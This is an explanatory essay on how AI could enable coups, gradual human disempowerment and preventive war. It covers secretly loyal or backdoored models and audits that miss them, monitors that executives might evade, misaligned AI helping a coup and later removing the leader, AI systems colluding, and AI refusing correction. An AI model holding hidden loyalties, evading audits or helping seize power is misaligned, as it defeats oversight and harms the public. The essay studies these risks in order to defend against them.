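Replacing people with AI would also make a plot easier to keep secret. If a coup needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 95%. The AI might refuse or report the plot, but copies of one model don't decide independently, so if one copy helps, most of the others probably will too.

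### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. One is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader, which could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of its scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, and nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson thinks such an army would go against the intention of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

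Another route is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI does the company's research, the executive could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and the army could eventually buy weapons run by AI with the same loyalty.

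The last is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Rising costs, accelerating research or a government takeover of AI development could leave only one or two leading projects. A project's security rules might keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, while the chief executive or a senior official demands an exemption. AI could also replace the researchers who would otherwise know how capable the models are.

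These dangers make each other worse. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that outside experts lack the skill to detect.

### A military coup

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Successful plotters usually take power without defeating the rest of the army. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that they win by convincing soldiers that everybody else has already accepted the new government. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Soldiers who dislike the plotters may still go along, because they don't want to fight fellow soldiers or end up on the losing side.

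Control of a minority of the armed forces can be enough to seize power. In Davidson's example, 10% of the machines in an automated army are secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Whoever moved first would then win, even though doing nothing when in doubt sounds like a safe rule for an armed robot.

To seize power with robots or drones, a plotter would need machines that can replace soldiers in large numbers. The plotter could be a head of state or general whom the machines openly obey, or an AI company executive to whom they are secretly loyal. Someone with much better hacking tools than the army's defenders could also take over some of the machines and disable the rest. Hacking them would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them, since they might share the same flaws.

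Forethought also describes a coup in which all the soldiers are human. In this scenario, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell those officers, all at once, that the coup has broad support. This seems much closer to what is possible today, since it takes only good hacking and officers who trust the adviser too much.

The best time to stop an automated coup is before the army deploys the machines, while lawmakers and defence officials can still decide whose orders the machines will follow and how many companies will supply them. After that, opponents might have only a few hours. If Singh is right, they would need to show publicly that important commanders were resisting, using communication channels the plotters didn't control.

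### A privately built army

Today, anyone who tried to build a private army would need many people and several years, and the government would notice. Davidson doesn't know of any arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. The manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and the army has other suppliers.

An AI company with a near-monopoly might not face these obstacles. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research and then replaces its employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories run by general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials. A head of state could try something similar by misusing military procurement to build a personal guard.

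This route requires the most from AI, which has to design new weapons, run the factories and supply the labour. Like economic dominance by one company, it also depends on the government not intervening first.

Other people could stop the company while it was still buying land, machines and electricity, but a factory for delivery drones looks harmless and may be legal. Forethought therefore wants oversight to depend on what a factory could make, whatever its owner says it is for. If the factory can switch to weapons within days, a government that waits for proof may act too late, and its attempt to break up the company could set off the coup.

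### An elected leader who removes the checks

A president or prime minister can also take control gradually from inside the government, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law to give the executive more power. Venezuela, for example, had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson thinks established democracies are much less secure against this than against a military coup.

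AI could help such a leader find legal loopholes, plan campaigns and watch opponents. Governments have many powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences while leaving supporters alone. AI could also replace officials who might have refused orders or talked to journalists. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, the government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were prosperous, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

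This route probably needs the least advanced AI of the three, because the leader already has legal authority and each improvement in AI helps a little. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, since quick feedback on whether a political plan worked is hard to get. AI used for surveillance and routine administration may therefore become dangerous sooner than AI used for political strategy.

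Courts, legislators, officials and voters would have many chances to stop the process, but it might never be obvious which was the last. Each step can look legal, and opponents may disagree about whether the situation is serious yet. Two steps are especially alarming. One is replacing the staff of bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission. The other is giving the leader personal command of automated forces, because protesters could then no longer hope that soldiers would refuse to move against them.

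### What is known about hidden loyalties in current models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. A secret loyalty can be much broader, with the AI itself judging when and how to help the person it serves. Researchers have trained simple versions of both into test models to study them.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties in geopolitics. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer about 36% of the time when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time when it also had the best additional tool.

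Three audits, each with a 58% chance of success, would have about a 93% chance of at least one success only if they were independent. They would not be, because success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the most resistant models, the best tools did little better than conversation, so repeating the same audit would often fail for the same reason. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testing mostly missed loyalties planted in small open models, while checking the training data found them.

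These loyalties were much simpler than one that could lead an AI to plan a coup. It is also unclear whether any widely used model has a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a leading commercial model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises this work, a secret loyalty has to be intentional, so this behaviour would count only if somebody had deliberately caused it without disclosing it.

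Company insiders are well placed to plant a loyalty in an AI system. *AI Integrity* (2026) also considers foreign states, terrorists and misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Insiders and misaligned AI would have direct access to the training systems, while states would have to break in or recruit someone. Terrorists would probably be limited to contaminating public data.

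The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Every secret loyalty benefits somebody, and the essay estimates that auditors most need to consider only about 25 people. Someone also has to give the order, so investigators can search the messages sent to research AI. Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check each other's work. This last defence fails if one company gets far ahead, which is more likely than not, according to the essay.

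### Who could misuse an AI company today?

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how much work AI companies have already given to AI. Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. It led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. About 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at any one time that August.

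An executive's suspicious instruction to an AI could easily go unread unless automated monitors flagged it. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those. There must therefore be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about one in every one or two million. An executive might also be able to exempt their own account from monitoring.

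People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But AI companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without people by 2027 or 2028. They report on their progress voluntarily, and each uses its own measures. They also haven't released their strongest models, so outsiders may not know what an executive can do with them.

Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 shows how much control a few people can have over such a company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the main classes of shares:

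| Shares | Who holds them | What they control | What ends that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had four trustees and one empty seat | Election of a majority of the board | No end date |
| Class F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors | Fewer than three founders belonging to that company for 90 days |
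| Class A | Public investors and the founders | At most 49.9% of the vote | No end date |

The founders' share of the vote is far larger than their share of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them and the same 50.1% of the vote.

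If there is no majority among the founders, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. So while all seven founders remain, any four who agree can win almost any vote on matters outside the trust's control, and public investors matter only when the founders are divided. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' control ends. This makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares began trading on 19 November.

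Founder control is common in technology companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out, for example, that Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta. The trust gives Anthropic a check that most such companies lack, because the directors it chooses could outvote the founders' allies and dismiss a chief executive who misused AI, but they would first have to find out about the misuse. Voting rules also don't determine who can give orders to an unreleased model, which may matter more for a coup than who elects the board. The computing power at stake is very large. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

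Companies and governments can restrain each other. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier can refuse some government uses of its AI. A federal court ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling is reassuring about the courts, but it came months after the designation, and a coup could be over in a day.

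### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most direct safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Developers could also train the AI that does their research to refuse any request to insert secret loyalties and to report the request to independent bodies. These refusals would serve as the check that human soldiers and officials provide now.

It is hard to write good rules for when an AI should refuse to help with a coup. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal, and the AI may not know enough to judge. Some steps towards a coup are lawful, and others look innocent on their own. Armies may not want weapons that might refuse orders. The people in charge of a model can also use a version without safeguards or train the refusals away, so refusal protects best against people who don't control the training.

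Audits for hidden loyalties are meant to catch this kind of tampering. Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to the model's internals, training data and training code. Companies could also divide development among several teams, require more than one person to review each change, and store a digital fingerprint of the finished model that would reveal later alterations. But an auditor with weaker AI than the company's may miss what the company has hidden, and if the auditor relies on the company's own AI, that AI may help conceal the tampering. Senior executives could also overrule the security staff, so Forethought thinks security has to work against executives too.

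Sharing access among several bodies would prevent one person from having much better AI than everyone else. Employees, auditors, legislators from all major parties and perhaps allied governments could use the same models for planning and for checking one another. But they would need enough computing power and expertise to use the models well, since a legislator with a few accounts could not keep up with a president who has a million AI advisers.

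Forethought also proposes rules for governments. AI shouldn't serve the interests of a political party, several companies should supply military AI, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several officials, and people could keep an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. A government in a war or an arms race may say it has no time for these safeguards. A leader might also use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put loyalists in charge of AI companies.

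A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The second point seems stronger, because a safeguard that forces a leader to start plotting years ahead, with more accomplices, could prevent many attempts even if it wouldn't survive a direct attack.

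### Would wider access be more dangerous?

The more people who have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that terrorists or rival states will get it. Suppose each organisation with access has a 2% chance of losing control of it in a given year. The chance that at least one loses control is then about 10% with five organisations and about 64% with fifty. But much of the protection against a coup probably comes from the first few additional organisations, since even one well-equipped watchdog can expose a plot. On these assumptions, giving a handful of organisations access is better than giving it to either one or fifty.

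Forethought suggests sharing each capability to a different degree. Strategic advice should usually be widely available. Hacking abilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee weapons research without making it public. This compromise is sensible but hard to carry out with general-purpose models, because the same model may be good at all three.

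The conflict between preventing a takeover and reducing other AI risks is sharpest for a single national AI project. Such a project might better protect its models from foreign spies and reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. But nobody else would have comparable AI to catch its leaders if they were corrupt, and the whole government might depend on their systems.

### Would a coup let a misaligned AI take over?

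Anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with weapons and government offices, while pushing aside the people who might notice that it had goals of its own. This risk might deter a leader who recognized it. Davidson agrees that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army, but he points out in the AXRP interview that a president who wrongly thought it was loyal might do so. The coup could then succeed, and the AI could remove the president later.

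Making AI more reliably obedient would reduce the second danger, but Davidson accepts that it could encourage coups if everyone knew that misalignment had been solved, because plotters would no longer have to worry that their AI would betray them.

A misaligned AI might help a person seize power and then keep them in office for years, while a dictator was still useful to it. The fact that the dictator stays in power therefore doesn't show that the AI is obedient, and we can't conclude from it that human and AI takeovers are alternatives, or that preventing one makes room for the other.

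An AI that refuses orders it considers illegitimate could stop a coup, but it might also refuse legitimate attempts to correct its mistakes. Audits, records of how people use AI, and using several independent suppliers don't have this drawback, which is a good reason to start with them.

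## Could AI systems gain the advantage without anyone seizing power?

AI systems could come to run much of society without anyone seizing power. Sotala's list of enablers includes two ways this could happen, and neither requires a single AI that is far stronger than all the others. One is collective takeoff, in which AI systems as a group outgrow humanity, and the other is a gradual shift of power from people to AI.

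### Many AI systems trading with one another

*Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) discusses an argument for collective takeoff from the writer Magnus Vinding, who holds that people are powerful as a society and not as individuals. Without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations, thirty people would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees do. On this view, an AI as clever as one person would achieve little alone, and its easiest way to become more capable would be to trade with human society.

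J. Storrs Hall made a similar argument in *Engineering Utopia*, presented at an AGI-08 conference workshop in 2008. He argued that the rest of the economy improves while an AI improves itself, so the AI does best to specialise and buy everything else. But Hall thought that AI systems would come to prefer trading with one another because people are so slow. In Sotala's example, a digital mind thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, so if another digital mind seemed to it to take an hour over a job, a person would seem to take six weeks.

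Hall imagined an AI economy that grows from 30,000 "human equivalents" to about 5 billion in ten years. That is about 17 doublings, or one every seven months. Growth like this is easy to underestimate. After five years, the AI workforce would equal about 12 million people, fewer than work in Australia. It would overtake the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers only in the last few months of the decade.

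OpenAI's computing capacity, about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, has recently grown at about this pace. But at current efficiency, another 17 doublings would take about seventy times as much electricity as the world now generates. Even if AI used all of today's supply, about six of the doublings would have to come from more efficient chips and software.

Thinking faster also helps only with mental work, so Hall's AI systems might still order manufactured goods from people. Vinding adds that nobody has written down most of the know-how that keeps an economy running, such as how to work the controls of an oil rig. Sotala replies that using this know-how is mostly a matter of recognising patterns, which AI is good at, and that companies will rebuild their operations around sensors and data until they no longer need it. Sotala's argument is more convincing for warehouses and data centres than for oil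 rigs. A community of AI systems could surpass humanity in mental work years before it could do without human manual labour, and during those years people could still refuse to build its chips or repair its power lines.

### Why people hand over decisions

Sotala gives cost, speed and quality as the ordinary reasons for automating work. A machine that does a job almost as well as a person may cost less than that person's salary, work longer hours and make fewer mistakes. Once simple AI has taken over the routine tasks, the remaining tasks require more flexibility, so it becomes more profitable to develop general AI and give it control.

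Competition then puts pressure on companies that would rather wait. If a company earns 5% on its sales and a rival uses AI to cut prices by 10%, the company has to cut its own costs or sell at a loss. Armies face similar pressure to let machines decide, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone and a human pilot may react too slowly in air combat.

Some decisions could pass to AI without anyone formally giving them up. Sotala describes an AI that only advises a company but has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The adviser doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a manager answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the AI answers 99% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 11% of the time, and the AI will be right in eleven out of twelve of those cases. If the manager overrules the AI, they will usually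 be wrong and have to explain why, whereas they have an excuse if they follow bad advice.

### Knight Capital

Costly mistakes might seem likely to stop this process. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million according to Sotala, or more than $460 million according to the stock market regulator, the SEC (2013). Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which set off an old, defective function. In 45 minutes, the software sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

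Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year, but the industry kept trading by computer. A firm that went back to human traders would have lost money to faster rivals every day, while disasters like Knight's were rare. If automation earns a firm an extra $100 million a year and brings a 5% annual chance of losing $460 million, the firm still gains $77 million a year on average. A start-up with only $10 million to lose has even less reason to be careful.

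Knight's software was much simpler than modern AI, and the loss fell mostly on the firm's own investors. The case is good evidence that companies will risk their own ruin to keep up with competitors, but weaker evidence that governments would let them take similar risks with everyone else's lives. The SEC already had rules requiring safeguards, and it penalised Knight for breaking them.

### Institutions that need people

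*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handing work over to AI could end in catastrophe even if each AI system does what its operator asks. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

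If AI does all this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate attempts to exert influence become weaker too. For example, a strike doesn't hurt a company that has no human workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that one obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could make things worse because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

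They see a similar danger in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but control less and less of the economy, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much as before. If their share fell to 5%, they would have half as much. Even with twice as much, people could have trouble if AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

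Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway, an encouraging exception, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive when a government has another source of income. But Norway still needs its people to work, run the government and serve in the army, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed people for these things.

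### Evidence from 2026

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, workers' share of income would probably fall. Kulveit and colleagues put that share at around 60% of American output for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of income on a broader measure of the economy, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

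Most of this decline came too early for modern AI to explain it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the share for businesses was 63.9% in early 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) index implies that it had fallen to about 56% by 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that the official measure is misleading because it counts customs duties and similar taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. Without them, he finds no fall between ChatGPT's release and early 2026.

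His data end just before the official share dropped from 53.7% to 52.7% in two quarters. At that rate, the share would reach zero in about 26 years, compared with about 125 years at its average rate of decline since 2000. Two quarters are too few to tell which rate better predicts future declines.

Even a clear fall in workers' share of income would mainly show money moving from workers to shareholders, who are also people. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay rose 0.7% over the past year after inflation.

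The share of decisions that AI makes would be a better test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The clearest figures so far come from Anthropic, which estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. The people who make the major decisions there see very little of the work behind those decisions.

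Consumers have also started to delegate tasks to AI agents. CNA reported in October that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to people who pay $20 a month. These agents can send email and buy things through the user's accounts. Ten million is under 3% of the two countries' population, and someone who lets an agent order groceries has not given up much control. Delegation is advancing very quickly in AI research, but there is little sign yet that people are losing influence over the economy as a whole.

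### Could workers, owners and voters keep control?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse. In the past, people who lost work to machines fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a strike in 2023. Many workers displaced by AI will be highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly.

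Resistance seems likely, but its success may depend on timing. The textile workers failed to stop the looms, while the writers succeeded largely because the studios still needed them. A strike after AI could replace them would have put much less pressure on the studios. Countries that held back on AI could also fall behind those that didn't, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think any solution needs international coordination.

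Ownership might protect people even if nobody needs their work, because shareholders receive the profits and elect the directors. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But many landowners stayed rich for generations, so their history is a better precedent for relative than for absolute disempowerment. Ownership also gives little control to a shareholder who follows an AI's advice on every vote. Some companies may have no human owner at all. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows someone to set up a company, bind it to follow an AI's decisions, and then withdraw.

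Voters could close such loopholes, tax AI profits or require a person to make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to work only temporarily, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. This seems too pessimistic about the near future. Safety and labour laws also cost companies money, yet many have lasted for generations, partly because human inspectors and judges enforce them. Enforcement may therefore be among the most important work for humans to keep doing.

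Another objection is that AI systems have no obvious reason to side with one another. They work for competing owners, who will want to catch any collusion. This is a good reason to doubt that all AI systems would unite against people, but it is a weaker one if most of them come from the same developer. Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2016), thought AI systems would be most likely to share goals in that case. They might then coordinate better than any group of people, even if none of them was superintelligent.

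Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to cooperate against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's description of a "production web" of automated companies that deal mainly with one another because doing so is faster. In this scenario, the companies eventually neither employ people nor sell to them, so they have no commercial reason to keep people alive.

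### Who would have the advantage?

Sotala classes a gradual takeover as a major strategic advantage (MSA) for the AI systems. Dependence on AI creates such an advantage only if some actor can withhold or misuse what people depend on, with consequences severe enough to kill about ten million people. That actor could be an AI system or the person it obeys. People also depend on the power grid, but that dependence alone gives the grid no advantage over them.

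| Situation | Who has an advantage |
|---|---|
| AI does most work, but people could replace it or manage without it | Nobody new |
| One company can switch off the AI that runs food and power supplies | The company has an MSA |
| The AI systems that run those supplies could refuse orders | The AI systems have an MSA |
| AI systems act together, supply all their own needs and can stop people from switching them off | The AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) |
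| Competing automated companies take the land and energy that people need | Possibly nobody |

A collective takeoff would lead to the fourth situation only if the AI systems could act as a group. If they obeyed thousands of different owners, there might be no DSA, but if they all obeyed one person, that person would have the DSA.

The last situation fits neither term well. Millions of people could die even though no company intended it and none could have prevented it alone. Someone looking only for an actor strong enough to dominate the world could therefore miss this danger. A more useful warning sign would be how long hospitals, food suppliers and power companies could keep running with their AI switched off. Months would give people time to change course, but if these services could last only hours, a government might be unable to switch the AI off even if everyone wanted it to.

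## Why could the race for an advantage cause a war?

The pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) could kill a great many people even if nobody gains one. A government that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly strong may decide to fight while it still can. It might launch this preventive attack years before anyone knows whether the rival's AI would be as powerful as feared.

### The commitment problem

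War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree about how a war would end could both do better by accepting that result without fighting. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is stronger, but nobody can make it keep the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

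Suppose two states divide a stake of 1 in each period. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stake from then on, but each side loses 0.1 per period because of the war. Each state has a 50% chance of winning today, but the leader's chance will rise to 95% once it has AGI.

If the follower fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period. To keep the peace, the leader could offer the follower the entire stake today. But once the leader has AGI, it could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 per period from fighting, so it would have no reason to accept less. The follower can therefore expect at most 0.15 in each later period.

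| Later periods | Follower's total if it fights now | Most it can count on in peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

With three or more later periods, the follower does better by fighting. But both states would do better if they shared equally forever, with each getting 0.5 per period. The leader would gladly sign an agreement to do so today and might intend to keep it. However, its next government might break the agreement, and by then the follower would be too weak to enforce it.

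This can happen even if the leader does nothing hostile and neither side is mistaken about the other. A small enough shift in power, or large enough losses from war, would remove the temptation to fight. If war made each side lose 0.25 per period, the follower would get only 0.25 by fighting now, but could hope for up to 0.3 later in peace. In this model, the follower can gain by fighting only if the expected shift in the odds (45 percentage points here) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war (20 points in the original example).

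A nuclear war would almost certainly be worse than that. A follower facing a nuclear-armed leader would therefore look for a less destructive option, such as sabotaging the leader's AI project, and hope the leader did not escalate.

### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study when the prospect of AGI might lead a state to attack. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, lists their four main variables:

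- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects
- how well the various ways of preventing it would work
- how much each would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect both to come quickly and last. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios that might lead to war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

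With the same numbers, the leader can also do better by fighting, even though the follower has more to fear. Suppose the leader already has AGI and would win a war with 95% probability, but the follower will soon catch up and make the odds even. The leader can get 0.85 per period by fighting now. In peace it can count on at most 1 today and 0.6 later, since by then the follower could get 0.4 by fighting. Fighting now is better for the leader even with a single later period (1.7 against 1.6), because the leader is already so strong that the follower has little left to offer it. The follower in the first example needed at least three later periods.

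A state with a monopoly on AGI would also know what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. But the monopolist could first demand that the follower stop its AI project and admit inspectors, and the follower might agree. The 95% figure also depends on the assumption that AGI would let the leader defeat even a nuclear-armed follower, which is doubtful.

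### Why beliefs matter

Whether a state attacks depends on what its leaders expect, so an attack could happen even if a DSA is impossible. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

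The follower might attack even if it isn't sure that AGI will shift the odds against it. Suppose it thinks AGI might shift them to 95 to 5, and that otherwise they will stay even. Over a long enough future, it would prefer to fight now if it put the chance of that shift above about 44%. It could therefore start a war to prevent a shift that was never going to happen.

Wars can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win, which is another of Fearon's explanations. If each state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 per period from war, and no division of a stake worth 1 can give both that much. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make such disagreements more common. Planes and missiles are easy to count, but tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces.

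There is some evidence that expectations about AGI affect what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an "AGI". Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise is a weak guide to what a president would do, but the participants disagreed partly because they defined AGI differently, and real officials could easily do the same.

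China's government may be less worried for now. IAPS expects China to watch American AI development closely and to have good intelligence about it, but notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Perry World House argues that leaders who understand how hard it is to win a decisive victory will have less reason to rush or to attack first.

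Import AI points out that telling government leaders that AI will change the world could help them prepare for it, but could also give them a reason to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would not make an aggressive bid to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

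Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's race to superintelligence threatens a state's survival, because the rival could either use the AI against others or lose control of it and endanger everyone. States would therefore act against the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert interference with training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to protect. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on the steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

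States have attacked projects they considered dangerous before. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war. But neither country had nuclear weapons, and each attack needed to destroy only one main target. A closer parallel is from 1963, when the Kennedy administration discussed an attack on China's nuclear sites that might have drawn in the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb the next year.

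In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes the objections he and two RAND colleagues have to MAIM. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Superintelligence will also probably emerge in many small steps, so there is no obvious time to attack. And a state might hope to finish building it before its rival attacked, since the AI could then protect it. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because MAIM requires both countries to be permanently ready to strike first.

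AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's AI progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even good intelligence on rivals could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose analysts review 100 of a rival's AI projects, and only one is a real bid for dominance. If they recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the other projects, they will raise about six alarms, five of them false.

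Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival's lead became insurmountable, so the threats will come whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. They think the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse to act into deterrence. This is a good answer to people who want governments to ignore the danger of sabotage, but a weaker one to Mazarr, who thinks governments can reduce the impulse itself.

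The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. A saboteur who wanted to delay one training run by a few months might only need to damage a single site or corrupt its software. But to prolong the delay, the saboteur would have to keep attacking a victim that was now on guard.

### Riding out the transition

Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects. A state can make an attack unlikely to work, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as shared technology. The threat of retaliation is a poor deterrent to covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

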